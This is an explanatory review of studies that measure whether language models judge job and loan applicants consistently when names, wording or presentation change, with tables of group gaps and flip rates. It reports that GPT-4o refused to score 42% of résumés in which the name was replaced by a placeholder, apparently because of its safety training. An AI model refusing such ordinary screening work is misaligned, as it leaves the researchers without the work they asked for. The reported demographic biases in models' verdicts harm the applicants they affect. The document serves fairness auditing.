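# Whether Language Models Judge People Consistently When Wording, Order or Names Change

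## What it means to apply a stable standard, and how instability is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and organisations now also use them to judge people by scoring job applicants, assessing loan applications and sorting complaints. Part of their appeal is that a program might be expected to apply the same rule to everyone, while a recruiter may read the fortieth résumé of the day differently from the first. Researchers test that expectation by making an *irrelevant change* to an application, which is a change that should not affect the decision, such as a different name or a rephrased sentence. They then check whether the decision changes.

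### From application to verdict

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes how a language model screens résumés. The organisation supplies the job requirements and a rule for turning qualifications into a decision, and the applicant supplies the résumé. The prompt, which is the text the model reads, combines these and specifies the answer format. Roy and colleagues tried six formats: a plain yes or no, a graded category, a numerical score, a check of each qualification in turn, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of a list. The model replies in text, and ordinary software extracts the verdict. Years of experience and the applicant's name both reach the model as words in the prompt, and nothing in this set-up guarantees that only the experience affects the result.

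Two runs of the same prompt can end in different verdicts. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one. If "yes" has a probability of 55% and "no" 45%, a random pick will accept the same applicant on some runs and reject her on others. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, explains that this removes the deliberate randomness but leaves a little variation.

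The rest comes from arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the sum. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes that order. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

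Such divergences can grow more when a model reasons at length before it answers than when it gives a one-word verdict. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable run-to-run shifts for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller ones near 0 or 1, so a rerun is probably most likely to change the verdict for an applicant near the borderline. An auditor can't always rely on the temperature setting to prevent this. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts an instruction to use temperature 0 but ignores it, according to the company's own documentation and a direct test in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took an economics exam. An auditor therefore has to measure how often the verdict changes on identical inputs before attributing a change to a name or a phrase.

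### Invariance and sensitivity

A judge applies a *stable standard* if its verdicts stay the same under irrelevant changes and move when relevant facts change. The staying-the-same half is invariance. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, write it as

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x,

where f is the judge, x the application and g the irrelevant change. Judging the altered application must give the same result as judging the original, and this must hold case by case, not merely on average. Sometimes sameness is the wrong demand. If a judge prefers the first of two candidates and the candidates then trade places, it should now prefer the second. Pres and colleagues cover such cases with a wider condition, equivariance: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the change in the answer that matches the change in the input. Ordinary training scores each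 answer on its own and so never checks either condition, which is why some researchers now train models on related prompts jointly.

Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a judge that says yes to everybody is perfectly invariant to names, wording and order, but such a judge is useless. The standard also requires sensitivity to relevant differences. Lacking a licence that the job requires should lower a candidate's chances, and more relevant experience should raise them.

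*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) measures both accuracy and stability on the same candidates. Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with known levels of qualification, and produced each résumé in five forms: the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose and one with damage typical of document conversion. An automatic check discarded versions in which the facts had changed. The models then scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of pairs of candidates. Where one candidate was stronger by design, their best model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave that candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs, but changing the presentation altered 29.6% of its pairwise decisions.

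They ran the same test on BM25, an old formula that matches keywords. Its decisions changed only 4.0% of the time, but it put the stronger candidate ahead in just 48.8% of pairs. This is the always-yes judge in a milder form, steady and not much good. (Chen and Xiao warn against crediting keyword matching with stability in general, because their rewrites deliberately kept many of the phrases that it looks for.)

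The models in that experiment are small, with public weights, and larger models can be much more sensitive to qualifications. In Castleman, Shen and colleagues' *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs, although the models tested there had more trouble when the two résumés were similar. This sensitivity score does not show how the model would respond to a new layout or name.

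### Group gap and flip rate

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 applications and submits each in two versions, identical except that version A carries a typically White name and version B a typically Black one. The *group gap* is the difference between the acceptance rates of the two versions. The *flip rate* is the share of applications whose two versions receive different decisions, in whichever direction. Let u be the number of applications that move from reject to accept when A becomes B, d the number that move from accept to reject, and N the total. Then

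group gap = (u − d) / N and flip rate = (u + d) / N.

| Reject to accept (u) | Accept to reject (d) | Group gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 points | 6% |
| 40 | 20 | 2 points | 6% |
| 60 | 0 | 6 points | 6% |

In the top row, the averages show no difference between the two names, yet 60 applications had different outcomes under the two names. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but all count toward the flip rate, so the gap can never be larger than the flip rate and can be much smaller. The flip rate, however, doesn't show which group loses. An audit that reports only one of these numbers can miss either a disadvantage to a group or a good deal of arbitrary treatment of individuals.

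The flip rate also includes the run-to-run variation described above. If 6% of decisions change when the auditor submits version A twice, a flip rate of 6% between A and B is no evidence that the name had an effect. Distinguishing a name effect from run-to-run variation takes repeated runs and a large enough sample. A flip is a sign of instability rather than error because, as Chen and Xiao point out, the changed decision may be the correct one.

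When the model returns scores, the group gap is the difference in average score between groups, and flips appear only once someone sets a cut-off. A half-point difference then leaves the outcome unchanged for most applicants but can change it for those just above or below the cut-off.

### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known formal version of the idea that a verdict should not depend on a person's group comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. On their definition, a decision is fair to an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in an imagined world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols:

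P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other group a′. Here Ŷ is the decision, A the protected attribute (race, say), a the person's actual group, X the facts that the decision-maker can observe and U the background facts that it cannot. The subscript A←a′ means "had A been a′". Given everything observed about this person, each possible decision must be as likely as it would have been had the person belonged to the other group.

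The definition relies on a causal model, which specifies what influences what, because changing someone's group in the imagined world also changes whatever group membership causes. Kusner and colleagues give a hypothetical example from car insurance, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars then charges members of that race more for no good reason, even if it has deleted race from its data.

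Experiments on language models usually test something narrower. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, restate the condition for a *matched pair*, two prompts that differ only in the words that indicate a group. The model should behave in approximately the same way on both. For yes-or-no decisions, the flip rate is the share of pairs that violate this condition. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls the same quantity the Unfairness Score, the fraction of individuals whose predicted label would change if their demographic information did. But a name swap leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged, so a model that marks applicants down for their neighbourhood or school could pass every name swap and still fail the test of Kusner and colleagues, as the insurer does with red cars.

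### Choosing what should not matter

No formula determines which changes belong in g, so someone has to judge what the decision ought to depend on before the measuring starts. For example, polished prose is irrelevant to a warehouse job but is evidence of skill for a copywriter, so a test that treats polish as irrelevant suits only the warehouse vacancy.

The usual presumption is that race, religion and gender should not affect a judgment, but there are exceptions. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from hiring. A clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. A judge that disregards religion would treat the cap and the hijab alike, and so get the law wrong.

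Most tests would not catch a model that wrongly ignores differences between groups. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume a fair model ignores group differences. In late 2024, they tested Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which had nearly perfect scores on established benchmarks, on new questions about when such differences matter. The two models seldom scored above 0.75 out of 1. Telling models to be unbiased mostly made them worse at recognising legitimate differences.

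Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, dispute the idea that models lack the ability to recognize when differences in treatment are warranted. They had ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether group membership should matter before answering each question. This procedure gave the best recognition of warranted differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, which fits their view that models often fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. A model may therefore score high on invariance because it understands what is relevant, or only because it falls back on equal treatment. However, Zhang and colleagues used only the value-based half of the benchmark, where the "right" answers include support for affirmative action in some occupations. People who reject those values would score the same replies differently.

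### One standard applied everywhere

Even a perfectly stable judge may have a rule that makes no sense. It might, for instance, reject everybody from a certain college because a few graduates in its training data happened to be poor employees. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a single employer who uses such a rule does not, for that reason alone, wrong the people it rejects. On their account a rule is arbitrary when it serves the employer's own aims badly, and employers owe applicants no duty to pursue those aims efficiently. (Rejecting someone because of race is wrong, but for a different reason.)

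Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary rules become a more serious problem at scale. A thousand human recruiters have different quirks, so an applicant rejected by one can try another. If one program replaces them all, the applicant faces the same quirks everywhere. Exclusion from a large part of the job or credit market is a serious harm that needs a justification. An arbitrary rule cannot provide one, and even a rule that serves the employer well may not be justification enough. Since several different classifiers often perform about equally well, Creel and Hellman recommend choosing one at random for each decision, so that the errors do not always fall on the same people. A flip rate would count this deliberate inconsistency as a fault.

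Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that sharing an algorithm need not leave more people without work. Firms that share a ranking do not all reject the same applicants, because the first firm hires the top candidate and the second can then hire the runner-up. With a fixed number of jobs, the number of people without one is fixed too. If three candidates apply to two firms that hire one person each, a shared algorithm can rank them in six ways, and a given candidate comes last, and so misses out, in two of them. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 pairs of rankings, and the candidate misses out in 12. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of missing out is one in three either way. In the model in Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), applicants on average even end up at firms they like better when the firms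 share an algorithm.

The objection is strong, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The number of loans that banks can grant or complaints that an office can uphold is not fixed in the same way, so a shared quirk there could well lead to the rejection of people whom a variety of judges would have accepted. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that if every available algorithm ranks some social group last, using the same one everywhere is certain to exclude a whole group, while using a mixture may not. There is some evidence of repeated rejection in practice. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce.

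### How consistent people are

The usual alternative to a language model is a person, and people often judge inconsistently. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each résumé a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of about 1.5. Better résumés also helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names, so the employers fell short on sensitivity as well as invariance. Roy and colleagues cite similar findings from private-sector hiring in India.

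*Name-swap audits* of language models are based on experiments of this kind, also known as correspondence audits. With human employers, researchers can measure a group gap but not a flip rate, because an employer would notice receiving the same résumé under two names. A language model keeps no memory of an earlier prompt unless someone supplies it, so an auditor can submit both versions and check whether the decision on each application changes.

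Disagreement between human judges on identical cases is easier to study where several people mark the same work. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports an average marking error of 0.051 between human markers of structured physics questions. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error of 0.185 to 0.197 when it marked without a reference solution, and about 0.11 with one. Recruiters probably disagree more than physics markers do, because they have no answer key. Unlike the figure for human markers, a flip rate measures a judge's disagreement with itself, so the closest human equivalent would be one recruiter who sees the same application again after forgetting it.

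## Experiments that change only the name: hiring and lending

A name-swap audit needs pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and most researchers invent them. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) started from 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies. For each advertisement they created four fictitious candidates, with schools, grades and past jobs that suited the area and the industry. They made two copies of each candidate's application, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. Each model read each copy in a separate request, along with the job title, firm and location, and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. This produced 24,024 pairs of answers for each of 14 models.

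A pair in which both copies get the same answer says nothing about who gains from the name. The evidence for a group gap lies in the split pairs, and McNemar's test checks whether they divide more unevenly than coin tosses would. If the model accepts only the White-named copy in b pairs and only the Black-named copy in c pairs, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If the name made no difference on average, a value above 3.84 would turn up less than one time in twenty.

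### What a name can and cannot signal

These experiments work only if the model connects each name with a group. Otherwise, it may show no gap between groups simply because it missed the signal. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues sampled 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter records and trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from a name. They kept the 20 names that most strongly predicted each group. They then asked the language models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

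Names differ in other ways too. Parents with different incomes and levels of education favour different names, so a gap between the results for White names and Black names may partly reflect social class. Using more names does not remove this problem if class and race are correlated across the whole list. Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion, and some suggest that a person or their family comes from abroad. More common names will also have appeared more often in a language model's training data.

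Many names reveal little about race. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) uses Williams as a racially neutral surname because 47.68% of Americans with that name are Black and 45.75% are White. Auditors use the most distinctive first names they can find, so their results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary name. But swapping names misses any bias that works through the rest of the application. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could often infer an applicant's group even without names and pronouns.

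### The first audits of language models

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, including mortgages, job offers, parole and organ transplants. They had a language model write a description of each decision, then filled each description with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts. In a second version, they replaced the stated race and gender with a name.

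The researchers recorded the probability p of a "yes" and converted it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which make shifts visible even when p is close to 0 or 1. Their discrimination score is the difference in log odds between a given person and a 60-year-old White man. If that man had a 50% chance of a "yes", a person with a score of +1 would have a 73% chance. With race and gender stated outright, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group, and disfavoured people over 60. When only a name signalled race, the racial preference was much smaller, and for Black applicants it was no longer statistically significant. An audit that states race outright can therefore exaggerate the preference a model would show with ordinary applications, which rarely mention race.

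Through a public records request, Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and used the 801 that contained both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, title, pronouns and college and masking other clues such as a mention of a husband. Eight models rated every version from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. In further tests, GPT-3.5, an early model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, showed the same pattern with four rewritten prompts and without the interviews. The pattern also held when the researchers moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

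Wilson and Caliskan, in a study first published in 2024, found a strong effect in the opposite direction. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of their tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names never had the advantage over White men's names.

However, Wilson and Caliskan tested three text-embedding models, not chat models giving verdicts. Text-embedding models turn each document into a list of numbers, and documents with similar content get similar lists. Search engines use such models to find pages that match a query. Here, the query was a job description, and the documents were more than 500 résumés, each under many names. They measured how well a résumé matched a job description by the cosine of the angle between their lists a and b, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), and selected the best-matching 10%. Changing the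 name on a résumé changes its list slightly, which can move the résumé above or below the cutoff.

The 85.1% figure is the share of tests, across three models and nine occupations, in which White names had the advantage. It doesn't measure how large the advantage was. Wilson and Caliskan also deliberately chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the American population, so part of the advantage may come from the names being more common. The advantage could still matter to applicants, because an employer that uses an embedding model to draw up a shortlist may never show the other résumés to a chat model or a recruiter.

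### Fourteen models and a change of direction

Gao and colleagues based their study on a field experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The firms called back White-named applicants 1.6 percentage points more often than Black-named applicants. The 14 language models come from eight developers and date from May 2023 to April 2026. In the table, a positive gap favours White or male names and a negative gap favours Black or female names. The flip rates are calculated from the counts of split pairs that Gao and colleagues report.

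| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Split pairs, race | Flip rate, race | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 1,396 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | −0.35 (n.s.) | 2,282 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 | 908 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 | 3,643 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | −0.70 | 975 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
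| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | −0.16 (n.s.) | 895 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | −0.37 | 1,942 | 8.1% | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | −0.16 (n.s.) | 2,803 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 | 2,219 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | −0.40 | 1,667 | 6.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 | 1,335 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | −0.14 (n.s.) | 1,775 | 7.4% | +0.11 (n.s.) |
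| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 | 547 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 | 1,406 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant. Release dates as Gao and colleagues give them.)

The only model from 2023 favoured White names and men. No later model significantly favoured either. Nine of the 13 significantly favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The gap for OpenAI's models went from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024, and was not detectable in 2026.

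These gaps are small. GPT-4o-mini accepted only the Black-named copy in 527 pairs and only the White-named copy in 381. Across all 24,024 pairs, that amounts to 146 more interviews for Black-named candidates, or about six per thousand applications (0.61%). With so many pairs, even this difference is clearly more than chance (the test statistic is 145² / 908, or about 23).

The flip rates are larger and do not follow the same trend. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the Black-named copy in 904 pairs and only the White-named copy in 871, a net difference of 33. But its decision changed with the name in all 1,775 of these pairs, nearly twice as many as for GPT-4o-mini.

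Some of the 1,775 changes may be run-to-run variation, which Gao and colleagues could not measure because they scored each copy only once. Another sign of instability is that GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and pool of job advertisements. That difference is far larger than any name effect in the study.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change of direction comes from post-training, the stage in which developers use human ratings and other feedback to shape how a model responds. In their view, early models reproduced patterns in their training text, later ones overcorrected, and the most recent are moving towards neutrality. This would explain why the one model that favoured White names also favoured men. But only one model represents the early stage, and nobody tested the explanation by varying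 the post-training. The two Llama models also came out only four months apart, yet the smaller had a gap of 3.01 points and the larger had no detectable gap. Size or some other difference between models may matter as much as the release date.

A gap near zero is more convincing if the audit also shows that the model responds to relevant differences. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, therefore includes a *positive control*, a relevant change that should affect the verdict. The models' verdicts did change with candidates' quality. Race and gender effects were very small, and they stayed small with weaker candidates, looser prompts and employer-style language about "culture fit". The models favored applicants who seemed more experienced, but most of this preference came from how the résumés were built, not from age bias.

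### Names that change a summary

Recruiters may ask a model only to summarise each applicant, then make the decision themselves. A name could still affect that decision through the wording of the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,073 synthetic résumés, real job advertisements and names signalling eight combinations of race and gender. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries. Each summary had to contain three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The models were not supposed to reveal gender, and almost none of the summaries contained the applicant's name.

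The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The fourth sentence usually changed little too, but in a minority of cases it changed a lot, mostly with the three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). For example, Llama summarised the same candidate for chief executive under two names. Under an Asian woman's name, the sentence described a capacity ("the ability to direct staff"), while under a Black man's name it described work done ("staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability").

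To see whether such wording affects decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had two models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, score applicants' fit from 1 to 10 and counted a score of 6 or more as a pass. Each applicant had eight versions, each under a different name. The flip rate is the share of the 28 possible pairs of versions in which one passes and the other fails, averaged over applicants. If k of an applicant's eight versions pass, that share is k(8 − k) / 28. For example, it is 12/28, or 43%, for an applicant who passes under two names and fails under six. The table gives the results for summaries written by Gemma.

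| What the judge read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Flip rate, Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé, with the name | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, the group differences were negligible, but more decisions flipped when the applicant's name was changed. The judge no longer saw a name that it could favour or mark down, while the differences in wording remained and affected all groups alike. An audit of group averages would have passed the procedure with the most arbitrary results. Adding the three factual sentences removed most of the instability, but not for the applicants whose fourth sentence varied most. Among the tenth of applicants with the largest changes in how active and responsible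 the sentence made them sound, 15.2% had scores at least two points apart under different names, compared with 7.2% when the judge read the résumé.

The name itself may not be the main cause of the large changes in wording, because most of the affected applicants' summaries were unstable anyway. Nghiem and colleagues also ran every prompt twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where the wording changed unusually much under a new name, it also did so when the name stayed the same. An employer could find many of these applicants by running each application twice, without knowing anybody's race or gender. No human recruiters took part, so it is not known whether they would react to the wording as the two models did.

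### Telling a model to ignore the name, or removing it

An employer that finds a name effect has two easy remedies, which are to add an instruction to the prompt or delete the name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared them in a Japanese setting. The researchers converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and considered each for a high-status and a low-status job in finance or healthcare. They used 12 pairs of male and female first names, chosen by their final sound and final written character, which together very strongly indicate gender in Japanese. Every applicant had the surname Sato, the most common in Japan. Five models scored the applicants from 1 to 10.

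In the Japanese experiment, female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, equivalent to an extra point for about one woman in six. They also scored 0.141 points higher on "Japanese workplace cultural fit", even though women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan. The preference for women was strongest in GPT-4o and not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Rozado's study of paired CVs also found a preference for women in nearly all of the 22 models it tested.

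Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed the models to disregard the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap was still 0.137 points, and the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, the preference for women became statistically significant with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

The name filter, a program that replaces names with a placeholder, removed almost the whole gap. This was inevitable, since it made the male and female versions identical. The identical prompts also provided an accidental measure of noise, because the two prompts in a pair received different scores in 17% of cases, even at temperature 0. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications with a placeholder, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety training, and the researchers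 had to leave the model out of that comparison.

Deleting names works less well on real applications, which contain other clues to race and gender. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the original teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. Those differences may reflect the applicants' qualifications, so they don't prove bias. But an employer cannot assume that deleting names hides race and gender from the model.

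Telling a model not to discriminate reduces disparities in some studies but not in others. Tamkin and colleagues told Claude 2.0 that discrimination was illegal, or that it should decide as if it had not seen the demographic details. The average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, which would move a 50% chance to about 54%, and the new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. Gaebler and colleagues added federal guidance against discrimination to their prompt for GPT-3.5, and the disparities persisted. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which such instructions were unreliable, as gaps can return when a prompt includes realistic details about the company.

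### Mortgages

Lending gives researchers a more precise outcome than a job interview, because a model can recommend an interest rate as well as approve or refuse a loan. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) uses real American mortgage applications and varies the applicant's race and credit score. The main experiment states the race outright. The revised version of August 2025 covers eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

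Bowen and colleagues' baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. It also recommended that Black applicants be charged interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher on average, or about $1,050 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a White applicant. The gaps were wider for applicants with low credit scores, at 13.3 percentage points for approval and 0.47 percentage points for interest. The other models showed similar patterns. Disparities also appeared when the researchers signalled race only by a name, or by a city with a larger or smaller Black population.

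Including race in the prompt made the model's loan recommendations less fair, with no sign that it made them more accurate. When Bowen and colleagues left race out, the model's recommended rates closely followed those of real lenders, and the racial gap disappeared once they accounted for credit risk. The gap returned when they put race back in. To check whether race helps predict repayment, they looked at a separate set of approved loans and found no significant difference between Black and White borrowers in how often they fell behind on payments.

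Bowen and colleagues tested an instruction to "use no bias", which eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 35 to 14 basis points. This is a much better result than in Japan. One possible reason is that they stated the race as a separate fact, which is easier to disregard than an impression given by a name. This is only a guess, because the tasks, models and wordings also differed.

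Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, think such instructions may hide a bias without removing it from the model. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants and had five open-weight models propose an interest rate for each, once as a Black and once as a White applicant. A short prompt gave only the credit score and the race. A longer prompt added income, loan size, existing debts and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A further version replaced the stated race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where very few students are Black. A positive number in the table means a higher rate for the Black applicant or the Howard graduate.

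| Model | Short prompt, race stated | Long prompt, race stated | Long prompt, university instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59 | +5 | +4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +13 | +32 | +16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | +20 | +14 | +1 |
| Command R | −97 | +23 | +12 |
| Command R+ | +10 | +16 | +12 |

(Average differences in basis points.)

Command R charged Black applicants almost a percentage point less with the short prompt, but it charged them more with the long prompt. The extra financial details reduced the gap in two models and increased it in two others. The averages again hide many individual differences. In the university version of the long prompt, Command R quoted 51% of the applicants different rates depending on the university. The universities are an imperfect signal of race, because a model could be responding to the school's reputation or to religion. Nearly all students at Brigham Young,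 for example, belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

Not every lending experiment finds a racial gap in approvals. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 judged 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically White or typically Black. It approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision changed with the name in 22 pairs, a flip rate of about 1.5%, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. A version of the same model without post-training approved every application, whatever the credit risk, so it would also pass a name-swap audit.

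### Names that sound foreign

Lenders also use models for smaller tasks, such as checking an applicant's bank statement. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted a deposit into a bank statement and varied only the sender's name. They asked seven models which deposits, if any, "could be of foreign origin". The models listed the inserted deposit in 15.7% of cases when the name was English and in 74.0% when it was not.

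The script of the names made a large difference. The models listed 92.4% of deposits with names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9% when Toles and colleagues wrote the same names in Latin letters. They listed 46.4% of deposits with Spanish or French names. GPT-5.5 listed none of the personal names in Latin letters and 70% of those in other scripts. American bank statements seldom contain Arabic or Chinese characters, so the figures for Latin letters are probably closer to what applicants would experience.

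Nothing in the entries except the name suggested that the deposits were foreign. They were labelled as transfers through ACH, an American payment network, and millions of people with Spanish or Chinese names live in the United States. The question may have invited the models' answers, though, because it asked which deposits *could* be foreign, and a foreign name is at least weak evidence. The likely harm is extra questions and delay for some applicants, since the models were not deciding on a loan. Toles and colleagues reduced the gap between English and other names from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points by having the models rate their confidence in each listed deposit and keeping only the deposits rated most certain. For GPT-5.5, this removed the difference for personal names.

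### Why the studies disagree about who loses

The embedding models preferred White names, most recent chat models slightly prefer Black names when they screen résumés, and several models offered Black borrowers worse mortgages. Some of these results don't really conflict, because embedding models that match documents and chat models that answer questions are different systems with different training. If Gao and colleagues are right about post-training, release dates explain some of the remaining disagreement. Tamkin and colleagues similarly speculated in 2023 that the people who rated Claude's answers might have had different preferences from the average American voter, or that training against racism and sexism might have generalised into a preference for the groups it was meant to protect.

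The audits disagree even about GPT-3.5, so release date cannot fully explain their different results. The model favoured women and minority applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, but men and White applicants in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The first experiment used long, real applications for teaching jobs and asked for a summary and a rating. The second used short, invented profiles for office jobs and asked for one word. OpenAI also released several versions of GPT-3.5, so the two teams may have tested slightly different models. Still, the disagreement suggests that the direction of a gap depends on the task and prompt as well as the model.

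Cook and Kazinnik's experiments support this. At low credit scores, Mistral quoted Black applicants higher interest rates than White applicants but was more confident about approving their loans, so the direction of the bias depended on which outcome was measured. It also depended on the role that the prompt assigned to the model. With the short prompt, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White applicants when told that it was a White loan officer, and 37 basis points less when told that it was a Black one.

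The choice of applicants also affects the size of the gap. If every candidate is strong enough to get an interview under any name, the experiment will show no gap. The mortgage experiment found the largest disparities among applicants with weak credit, so its average would have been smaller if most of the borrowers had been strong.

An average for one characteristic can hide how models treat people with a particular combination of characteristics. Wilson and Caliskan found the worst outcomes for Black men, which could not be seen from the average for Black applicants or the average for men. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), women, Black applicants and people with degrees each had an advantage, and White men without degrees had the lowest or second-lowest average rating in 46 of 54 combinations of model and scenario. A degree may be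 a legitimate qualification for some of those decisions, so the advantage for people with degrees is not necessarily a fault. However, an audit that compares only White with Black applicants, or only men with women, can get a different result depending on how many of its applicants have degrees.

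## Experiments that reword the instructions or the application

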